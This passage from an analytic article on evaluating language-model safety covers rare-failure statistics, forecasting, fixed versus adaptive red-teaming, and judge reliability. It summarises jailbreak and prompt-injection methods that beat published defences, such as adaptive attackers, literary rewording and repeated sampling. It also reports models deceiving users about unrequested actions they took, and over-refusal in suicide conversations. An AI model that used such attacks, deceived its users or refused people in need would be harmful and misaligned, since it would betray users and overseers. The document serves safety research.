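Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of about 153. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2%, compared with 0.57% for independent prompts. This is a rough approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

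Writing more versions of the same requests would barely help. A set of 520 prompts divides into about 21 families of 25. With a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size could not exceed about 210, however many versions the testers added.

When a test draws several answers to each prompt, the share of prompts that fail can differ from the share of answers that fail. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that four in 328 is a rate per prompt, while users receive individual answers. Readers cannot work out the failure rate across all 1,640 answers because Anthropic did not publish how many of them were harmful.

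A clean result on one wording of a request can be poor evidence about how a model will respond to a similar wording. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time for the most dangerous rewording.

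The test prompts also have to resemble the ones users will send. Suppose a model fails on only one kind of prompt, which is very common among users but almost absent from the test. A test of almost any feasible size could find no failures, even though the model fails often in use.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the user messages. This is unsurprising because the test prompts are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur could not measure how closely they resemble real attacks because there is no large public collection of such attacks.

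OpenAI has better evidence on whether the difference matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a new one. They used the failure rate in these replies to forecast the model's failure rate after release. They compared this method with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

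For kinds of forbidden content whose rate later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The existing tests predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the replayed conversations were no better overall than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but they observed it 35.2 times. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

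Replaying real conversations is also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. It adds that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a run of a million. By the formula above, such a run would miss the failure about 90% of the time.

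### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The main response to these limits is that a pass/fail mark discards useful information. A model may refuse two prompts in a test even though it would answer one harmfully once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this difference to predict failures that a test has not yet produced.

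They begin with a sample of prompts and estimate each one's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. They then assume that the top of the distribution has a shape known as a Gumbel tail, one of three that the mathematics of extreme values allows. Under this assumption, the scores fall roughly on a straight line:

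ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. To forecast the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts, they use it to find the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed and convert that score back into a probability.

To test the method, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude that readily complies with harmful requests write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

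Forecasts based on the ten highest scores had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

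Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts would succeed if the model answered each once. This chance could be high even when no prompt had a high elicitation probability, because small risks add up over many uses. A developer who removed the few worst prompts might therefore leave much of the risk.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which takes little computation. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the true risk could be higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword specific to each substance. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

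The method does not contradict Kaur's impossibility theorem, which covers tests that only count passes and failures. It provides more information per prompt, but it needs either many answers to each prompt or access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

Angell and colleagues later addressed the problem of the fixed sentence. They altered a model internally so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This let them estimate the chance of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need by repeatedly sampling the original model.

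Angell and colleagues also tested whether such estimates could predict the risk from new prompts. They divided their 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, which supports working from each prompt's probability. But this test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random division would put versions of the same request in both. Angell and colleagues also based their forecasts on the observed distribution of risks, so they did not test the straight line. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

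*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) approaches rare failures in steps. At each step, the method scores how severe each answer is, keeps the prompts that produced the worst answers and searches for similar prompts that produce even worse ones. Multiplying the shares kept at each step gives the overall probability, so four steps that each keep one prompt in ten reach failures that occur once in 10,000 prompts. This works only with a graded score, because a pass/fail mark would not show which passing answers came closest to failing.

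Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, but they studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power, not dangerous content. They generated their prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, and they warn against treating the resulting probabilities as estimates of how often users will encounter this behaviour.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a related method that concentrates sampling on the inputs most likely to cause errors. The paper reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 questions, but the questions were school mathematics problems.

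These estimates can also mislead. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some existing methods often found no input that triggered the event and so gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a clean result. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, which may be the safer error when a failure would be catastrophic.

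Forecasts for a real product would also have to extend much further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues forecast for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, while a popular model may receive billions. They assumed that users would draw their prompts from the same population as the testers, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. The forecast does not apply to an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the next attempt, because those prompts no longer come from that population.

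## Fixed tests and tests that adapt

A static test set can't imitate an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the next prompt, because its inputs never depend on the model's answers. Even a ten-turn conversation is static if the user's lines are fixed in advance. A test can also be partly static. Some of the tools described below start from a fixed list of scenarios and adapt only once a conversation begins.

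### How fixed tests lose their value

A fixed test can lose value without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on text from the web, where researchers also publish their test sets. A model's training data may therefore include a test's exact prompts, perhaps alongside the approved refusals. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may refuse the published wording of a request but answer a paraphrase, so its score partly measures memorization. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because companies seldom publish their training data.

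Developers also deliberately train models on known attacks. This is a sensible way to fix a known weakness, but it makes those attacks a poor measure of how the model will handle new ones. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe an adaptive testing system built at Microsoft and suggest turning the failures it finds into training data. They warn that developers would need to keep other prompts back for testing, or they could mistake memorisation for a better defence.

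A model may also learn to refuse requests that look harmful without learning to recognise harmful requests in general. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, using requests from AILuminate, a public safety test. They had a language model rewrite the requests as literary and scholarly exercises with the same harmful aim, then sent both versions to 31 models. Three other models voted on whether each answer was safe.

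The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% (the paper gives both 55.75% and 55.14%). Success rates ranged from 37% for the least effective style to about 65% for the most effective. Anthropic's models had the lowest failure rate on the rewritten requests, at 16.7%. The failure rate of Moonshot AI's models rose by 72.5 percentage points.

Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too much on familiar wording. That is plausible, but the rewriting also gave the model a demanding piece of analysis to do, which may have made the harmful aim harder for it to detect. Since the judges only labeled answers safe or unsafe, the rates don't show whether the answers were as useful to a criminal as direct ones would have been.

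This benchmark is a static, single-turn test, so a fixed test can still find many failures if its prompts are unfamiliar, at least until developers train on those prompts.

Even a secret test set with varied wording would not show what happens when attackers respond to a defence. If a company installs a filter that blocks every attack on a list, attackers will stop using those attacks.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

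In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested how much it matters whether attacks adapt to the defence. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, examines 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For most of them, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero, usually against fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose automated ones.

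The researchers used automated attackers that revised their attempts according to how each defence responded. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist malicious instructions in the material it reads, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Even against PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, the attacker succeeded 71% of the time.

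The clearest comparison uses 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a test of agents doing simulated office work and travel planning. In each task, the attacker hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read. The table gives the attack success rates for two models with several of the defences.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
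|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks. A developer relying on the fixed attack would have had no reason to add a defence and no basis for choosing one.

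The gap may partly reflect the number of attempts rather than adaptation. The fixed attack was a single template, while the adaptive attacker could make up to 800 attempts per task. By the rule of three, the fixed attack's zero successes in 80 tasks are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3.75% per attempt. Successful adaptive searches against undefended GPT-5 Mini needed a median of 58 attempts. At a 3.75% success rate, an attacker making 58 independent attempts without adapting would have an 89% chance of succeeding. The adaptive figures are still the more realistic guide to what a determined attacker could do, because real attackers can also try again.

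The researchers deliberately gave attackers ample computing power and, in many cases, knowledge of the defence. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much harder it made an attack, and they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. They also left out designs in which an agent plans all its actions before reading outside material. Such designs would have defeated the attack in most of the chosen tasks, though they limit what an agent can do.

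As a group, people did better than the automated search. More than 500 entered an online competition that included many of the same defences. Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because many people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

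### How an adaptive test works

In CART, an adaptive testing system from Zhang and colleagues, one model (the attacker) writes the prompts, a second is the target and a third acts as judge. The attacker often starts from a seed, a stored example of a known risk, such as a published harmful request. It can change the seed's setting, language or format, or invent a new prompt for the same kind of risk.

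The target then answers. If it is an agent, it can call imitation tools that record its actions but don't touch real files or send real e-mail. The judge marks the result as a pass or a fail. For a failure, it also estimates the severity, how widely the harm could spread, how easily the failure could happen again, and its confidence. The software combines these estimates into a risk score from 0 to 5 and saves the full record.

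The next step is what makes the test adaptive. CART divides its tests into 12 categories of risk, such as inventing facts or exceeding permissions, and tries each one early in the run. After that, it usually chooses a category by a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures so far, the software draws a random number from this distribution:

θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

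The search then tests the category with the highest draw. After f failures in n tests, a category's average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2), which is 57% for three failures in five tests and 8% for no failures in ten. An untested category averages 50%. The search therefore favours known weaknesses, but because the draws are random, it sometimes returns to a category that has looked safe. In one run, the first failure came on the thirteenth test, and 58 of the 87 tests after the opening round went to the two weakest categories.

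A search like this could easily keep rewriting its first successful prompt. CART therefore shows the attacker short descriptions of its 12 most recent prompts and the five with the highest risk scores, and requires the attacker to vary its next prompt.

Testers also need a stopping rule. CART stops after a set number of rounds, 1,000 for most of the main experiments and 3,200 for the agent tests. Other testers may stop at the first failure or when new failures become rare. A tester who keeps going until something fails will never report a test without failures, so testers have to set the rule before the test begins.

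Someone has to verify the failures, because an automated attacker will exploit flaws in the judge as readily as flaws in the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, one attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which did not show that the defence was weak. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand. Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 of CART's judgements, and the models agreed with the pass/fail verdict 98.9% of the time. But the reviewers were all language models and may make the same mistakes as the original judge.

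The main experiments tested seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compared CART with sending the stored examples unchanged. CART found a higher failure rate for every model with a comparison figure. The difference was largest for agents, where the unchanged examples produced almost no failures.

Adaptation may explain only part of this advantage. In one experiment, the stored examples were harmful requests, while CART also looked for invented facts and unnecessary refusals. These had some of the highest failure rates, and jailbreaks had one of the lowest. CART also rewrote the examples, so some of its advantage may come from the new wording. Zhang and colleagues did not compare CART with a system that rewrote prompts at random, but they propose this comparison for future work. They also published no confidence intervals.

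### Adapting across environments and conversations

CART learns from one prompt to the next, but each of its tests of text models has only one turn. Other tools adapt over several turns.

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu et al., 2025) tests agents that work across several simulated environments, such as a customer database and a fraud-detection system. Language models wrote its 1,986 short attacks in advance. During a test, a controlling model picks each attack from a shortlist, favouring those that use information it has already obtained or that open up a new environment. For example, it can use a customer number found in one system to attack another. After repeated failures, it goes back to an earlier point and tries a different route. The individual attacks are largely fixed, but their order depends on how the agent responds.

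Lu and colleagues tested 12 models available in 2025 and found attack success rates from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B. The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 68% for long chains of attacks, but this rate is defined by counting individual steps. An attacker can succeed at several steps without reaching a serious goal. When a planned five-step attack failed, the researchers recorded the longest part that had worked. This shows how far an attacker could get, but it makes the results hard to read as the share of planned attacks that succeed.

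Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses an "auditor" model to hold whole conversations with the model being tested, the target. Anthropic argued that models now have too many possible behaviours for researchers to test by hand. A tester supplies a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. The auditor sets it up, plays the other parts and chooses each message after seeing the target's reply. A judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user. The list of situations is fixed, and the auditor carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

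Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new situations, bringing the total to 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each tested every target once in every situation, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users by taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting what it had done.

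The current major version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Testers can now change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish tests models inside real coding products. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target keeps the product's own system prompt and tools, which the auditor would otherwise control. This should make the results more relevant to the product, and it makes the session harder for the model to recognise as a test.

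Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, a tool Anthropic released in December 2025. Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth than Petri, which looks for many kinds. For example, a developer could use Petri to notice that a model sometimes flatters users, and then use Bloom to study the flattery.

### Why a search does not measure how often failures occur

An adaptive search concentrates on areas where it has already found failures, so it will usually produce a higher failure rate than a test that covers all areas equally. Suppose a model fails half the time in one area and never in nine others. A static test with the same number of prompts in each area would give a failure rate of about 5%. A search that put 60% of its prompts in the weak area would give about 30%. If one user message in 1,000 falls in that area, users would see a failure rate of about 0.05%.

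Weighting each area by its share of real messages would not fully correct this, because the search also favours the most damaging prompts within each area. Angell and colleagues could correct for their biased sampling because they knew how likely the original model was to write each answer, but nobody knows how often users would write prompts like those an attacker model produces.

Running the search for longer doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated one CART experiment with seven judges, always using the same attacker and the same target, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Between 225 and 285 tests, the average failure rate barely changed, from 57.73% to 57.83%. They took this as a sign that larger runs give stable estimates. But the final rates ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge, so each stable estimate described a particular combination of attacker, judge and target.

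Success rates in human testing can also depend on who takes part. In one challenge in *The Attacker Moves Second*, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with one. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Participants varied widely in skill and chose how often to try, so a few persistent people could have changed either rate.

A stronger attacker can also make a newer model look worse. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi with every combination of seven attackers and seven judges. Averaged across the judges, Kimi failed 12.7% of the time when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the prompts and 57.8% when GPT-5.5 did. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation in the results, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The rest came from particular pairings of attacker and judge, and from chance.

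Suppose a company had tested Kimi with the weaker attacker and then tested its successor with the stronger one. If the successor failed half as often as Kimi against any given attacker, the reported failure rate would still rise from 12.7% to about 29%, making the safer model look more than twice as likely to fail. To avoid this, testers need to run the new attacker on both models, with the same judge, budget and stopping rule.

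Changing the scenarios can also reduce the number of failures a test finds. When Anthropic made Petri's situations more realistic, several models took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. Some had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material. Anthropic also says Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the situations could provoke a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

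### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test makes models easier to compare, and it also takes less computation and time than an adaptive one. Each CART round needs an attacker, a target and a judge, and can't start until the previous round finishes. A fixed test needs no attacker, and the tester can send all the prompts at once.

Fixed inputs also make it easier to tell why a result changed. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven judges the same stored prompts and the same answers from Kimi, the failure rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%, and all the differences came from the judges. In an adaptive run, each judge's decisions influence the later prompts, so two judges are soon scoring answers to different prompts.

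A fixed test can help rank defences even when it greatly overstates how well they work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON did best against both the fixed attack and the adaptive one, though under the fixed attack they appeared to stop every attempt. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack couldn't be used to rank the defences because every result was zero.

Failing a fixed test is also a serious warning, because anyone can copy a published attack. Developers can include such attacks in a regression test, which checks whether a new version has brought back an old fault. They can run this test after every update and use the adaptive search only for major releases. CART records where each prompt came from, so developers can add the attacks it discovers to the fixed test, and reviewers can see which prompts came from published sets that may have been in the model's training data.

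Saved attacks can make a new model look safer than it is because some of them worked only by chance. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts that each work 5% of the time and saves the 50 or so that succeed. If the tester sent those 50 to the same model again, only two or three would work. A developer who sent them only to the new model could see the success rate fall from 100% to 5% and wrongly conclude that the new model was safer. Running each saved attack several times on both models would reveal the mistake.

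## What a pass/fail verdict measures

In both fixed and adaptive tests, a judge usually marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and the tester turns the marks into a rate. Two testers can report different rates for the same answers, because the rate also depends on what they count as a failure, who judges the answers, and how they combine repeated attempts.

### What lies behind an attack success rate

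Besides the standard and the judge used as a proxy for it, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two other parts of the calculation. The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests the test should represent and in what proportions. The aggregation rule combines the results of several attempts at one goal into a single result.

The aggregation rule alone can change a success rate greatly, as the earlier example of ten tries showed. If a tester allows 100 independent attempts per goal and counts the goal as a success when any attempt works, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a success rate of about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

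Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing a best-of-100 rate with a single-attempt rate. The second is measurement validity: each rate must accurately estimate its own quantity, which depends on the prompts and the judge. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not satisfy either condition.

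### Best of 392 against a single answer

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of odd characters to the prompt. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported that the attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG.

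The success rate for Generation Exploitation was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, eight from each of 49 settings, while the rate for GCG was based on one answer per prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two rates can't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% under almost every setting, which suggests that the settings did little by themselves. However, the best-of-49 rate rose as the answers became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of failure on many requests, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others.

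An average failure rate of 20% can describe a model that always fails on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, or one that fails a fifth of the time on every request. If the tester tries each request 49 times and counts it as a failure when the model fails at least once, the first model still scores 20%, while the second scores nearly 100%.

Repeating a request can work about as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with the sampling randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and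 counts its best attempt should show that it works better than repeating the original request.

Scoring the best of many attempts is useful for modelling an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a good answer, while scoring a single attempt is closer to modelling a user who asks once.

### Prompts that miss the standard

Even when two success rates are based on the same way of counting attempts, the prompts can make them invalid. Ten of the 160 requests supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, and the original study reported a success rate above 80% for them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten with the policy probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule.

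Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials, without naming a candidate or an audience. A model that only answers yes has not helped run a campaign. One of the adult content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. High success rates in these categories are weak evidence that the models were unsafe.

Failure rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. If the prompts about crime are blunt and the prompts about hate speech are subtle, a model may do worse on hate speech only because that part of the test is harder. The comparison makes more sense when both sets of prompts come from real use, since the rates then describe what users encounter.

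### How judge errors distort a rate

Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate will then be, on average:

Reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of answers, and the judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. In 10,000 answers there are 100 failures, and the judge catches 80 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe answers. The tester therefore reports 278 failures, a rate of 2.8%, but fewer than a third of them are real.

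These errors also hide progress. If the developer halves the true failure rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α, but small errors in those rates can change the result substantially. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers but the tester believes it flags 2.5%, the corrected failure rate comes out at 0.36% instead of 1%. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the tester would have to check about 3,000 safe answers by hand.

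False alarms also add up when the tester makes many attempts at each goal and counts only the most successful one. With the same judge and 100 answers per goal, a model that never failed would appear to fail on about 87% of goals if the judge's errors were independent. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the apparent successes of such attacks by hand.

A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models fail half the time and the judge correctly scores about 80% of each model's answers. The reported failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures in one model and wrongly marks more safe answers as failures in the other. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem.

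In one reported case, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. When fixed rules determined whether an attack had worked, the success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on nearly 5.3 million answers and found that success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

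### Eight judges and the same answers

Wan and colleagues measured these effects by giving eight judges the same 1,040 answers. The answers came from GCG attacks on two Llama models, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found 48 failures. The percentages in the table are attack success rates.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Failures missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
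|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
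| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The eight judges all agreed on 928 answers, clearing 918 and flagging ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included most of the failures (39 of 48).

Human labels showed little difference in safety between the two models, but a researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was safer, and one who used only OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, because it scores the answer without the request.

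Some of the disagreement between judges comes from their different standards. A judge can measure whether the model did what the user requested or whether the answer could cause harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes/no judge with criteria treated it as a parody.

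The human labels also depended on the criteria Wan and colleagues chose. For weapons and hacking, they counted any answer that gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, they required a plausible risk of harm. Another person might have labelled some answers differently, so the table measures only disagreement with one careful reader's judgement.

### How far judges agree

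Researchers often report the percentage of answers on which two judges agree. This can be misleading when failures are rare, since two careless judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each judge assigned passes and fails at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

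In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two language models judging whether answers were unsafe gave the same verdict 95.2% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. These figures are consistent with each model flagging about 8% of answers, in which case they would agree about 85% of the time by chance. The main judge agreed more closely with a human, with a kappa of 0.86, but the sample for that check deliberately included extra unsafe answers, which tends to raise kappa.

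Agreement between judges also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge answers on six yes/no questions, such as whether an answer was safe and whether it included enough warnings. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and other obvious harms, but less consistent about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, and the other judges generally disagreed.

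The researchers also translated the answers into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On the regulated advice, a judge called Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.09. It had given nearly every answer the same label, so the high percentage was poor evidence of reliability. The low alpha is also hard to interpret, because a few disagreements can pull it down when one label dominates.

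People disagree with one another about whether answers are harmful, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five language models had a kappa of 0.78 with a majority vote of three people, while the people had a kappa of 0.84 among themselves.

A single agreement figure doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept spoken input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed only three of the 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. A developer who relied on this judge would have a reason to train models to give short refusals with nothing added.

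A judge's error rates can also look lower than they are. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge had a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% on 270 answers, and concludes that the true attack success rates are probably higher than the reported ones. But both rates are percentages of all 270 answers. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the answers were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

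With those error rates, a judge understates failure rates above about 50% and overstates lower ones. It would report a failure rate of about 14% for a model that failed 1% of the time. Researchers therefore can't validate a judge on a model that fails often and assume it will work equally well on one that rarely fails.

### Why refusal is a poor stand-in for safety

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies treat refusing a harmful request as the safe outcome. That is reasonable when someone asks for a bomb recipe, but some people who mention a dangerous subject need an answer.

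Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about suicide and asks whether life ever gets better. If the chatbot says it can't discuss the subject, it would pass a test that checks for refusals. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, point out that suicide-prevention guidance recommends acknowledging the person's distress, staying engaged and connecting them with support. A bare refusal does none of this, and giving only a helpline number may not respond to what the person said.

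Goel and colleagues gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and scored refusal separately from the risk in each response. Their risk score used 29 yes/no items covering inattention, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts, while most of the others almost never refused.

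The models that engaged rather than refusing were not necessarily safe. On posts from a Reddit support forum, the share of responses with at least one problem ranged from 18% to 64% across models, and the most common problem was inattention to what the person had written. The test was strict, since a problem on any one of 29 items counted, and a language model did the scoring. Even so, the results show that models with low refusal rates and models with high ones can both give poor responses.

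Goel and colleagues also tried telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts. The models engaged more, but their responses were not reliably less risky. Giving the models a response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risk.

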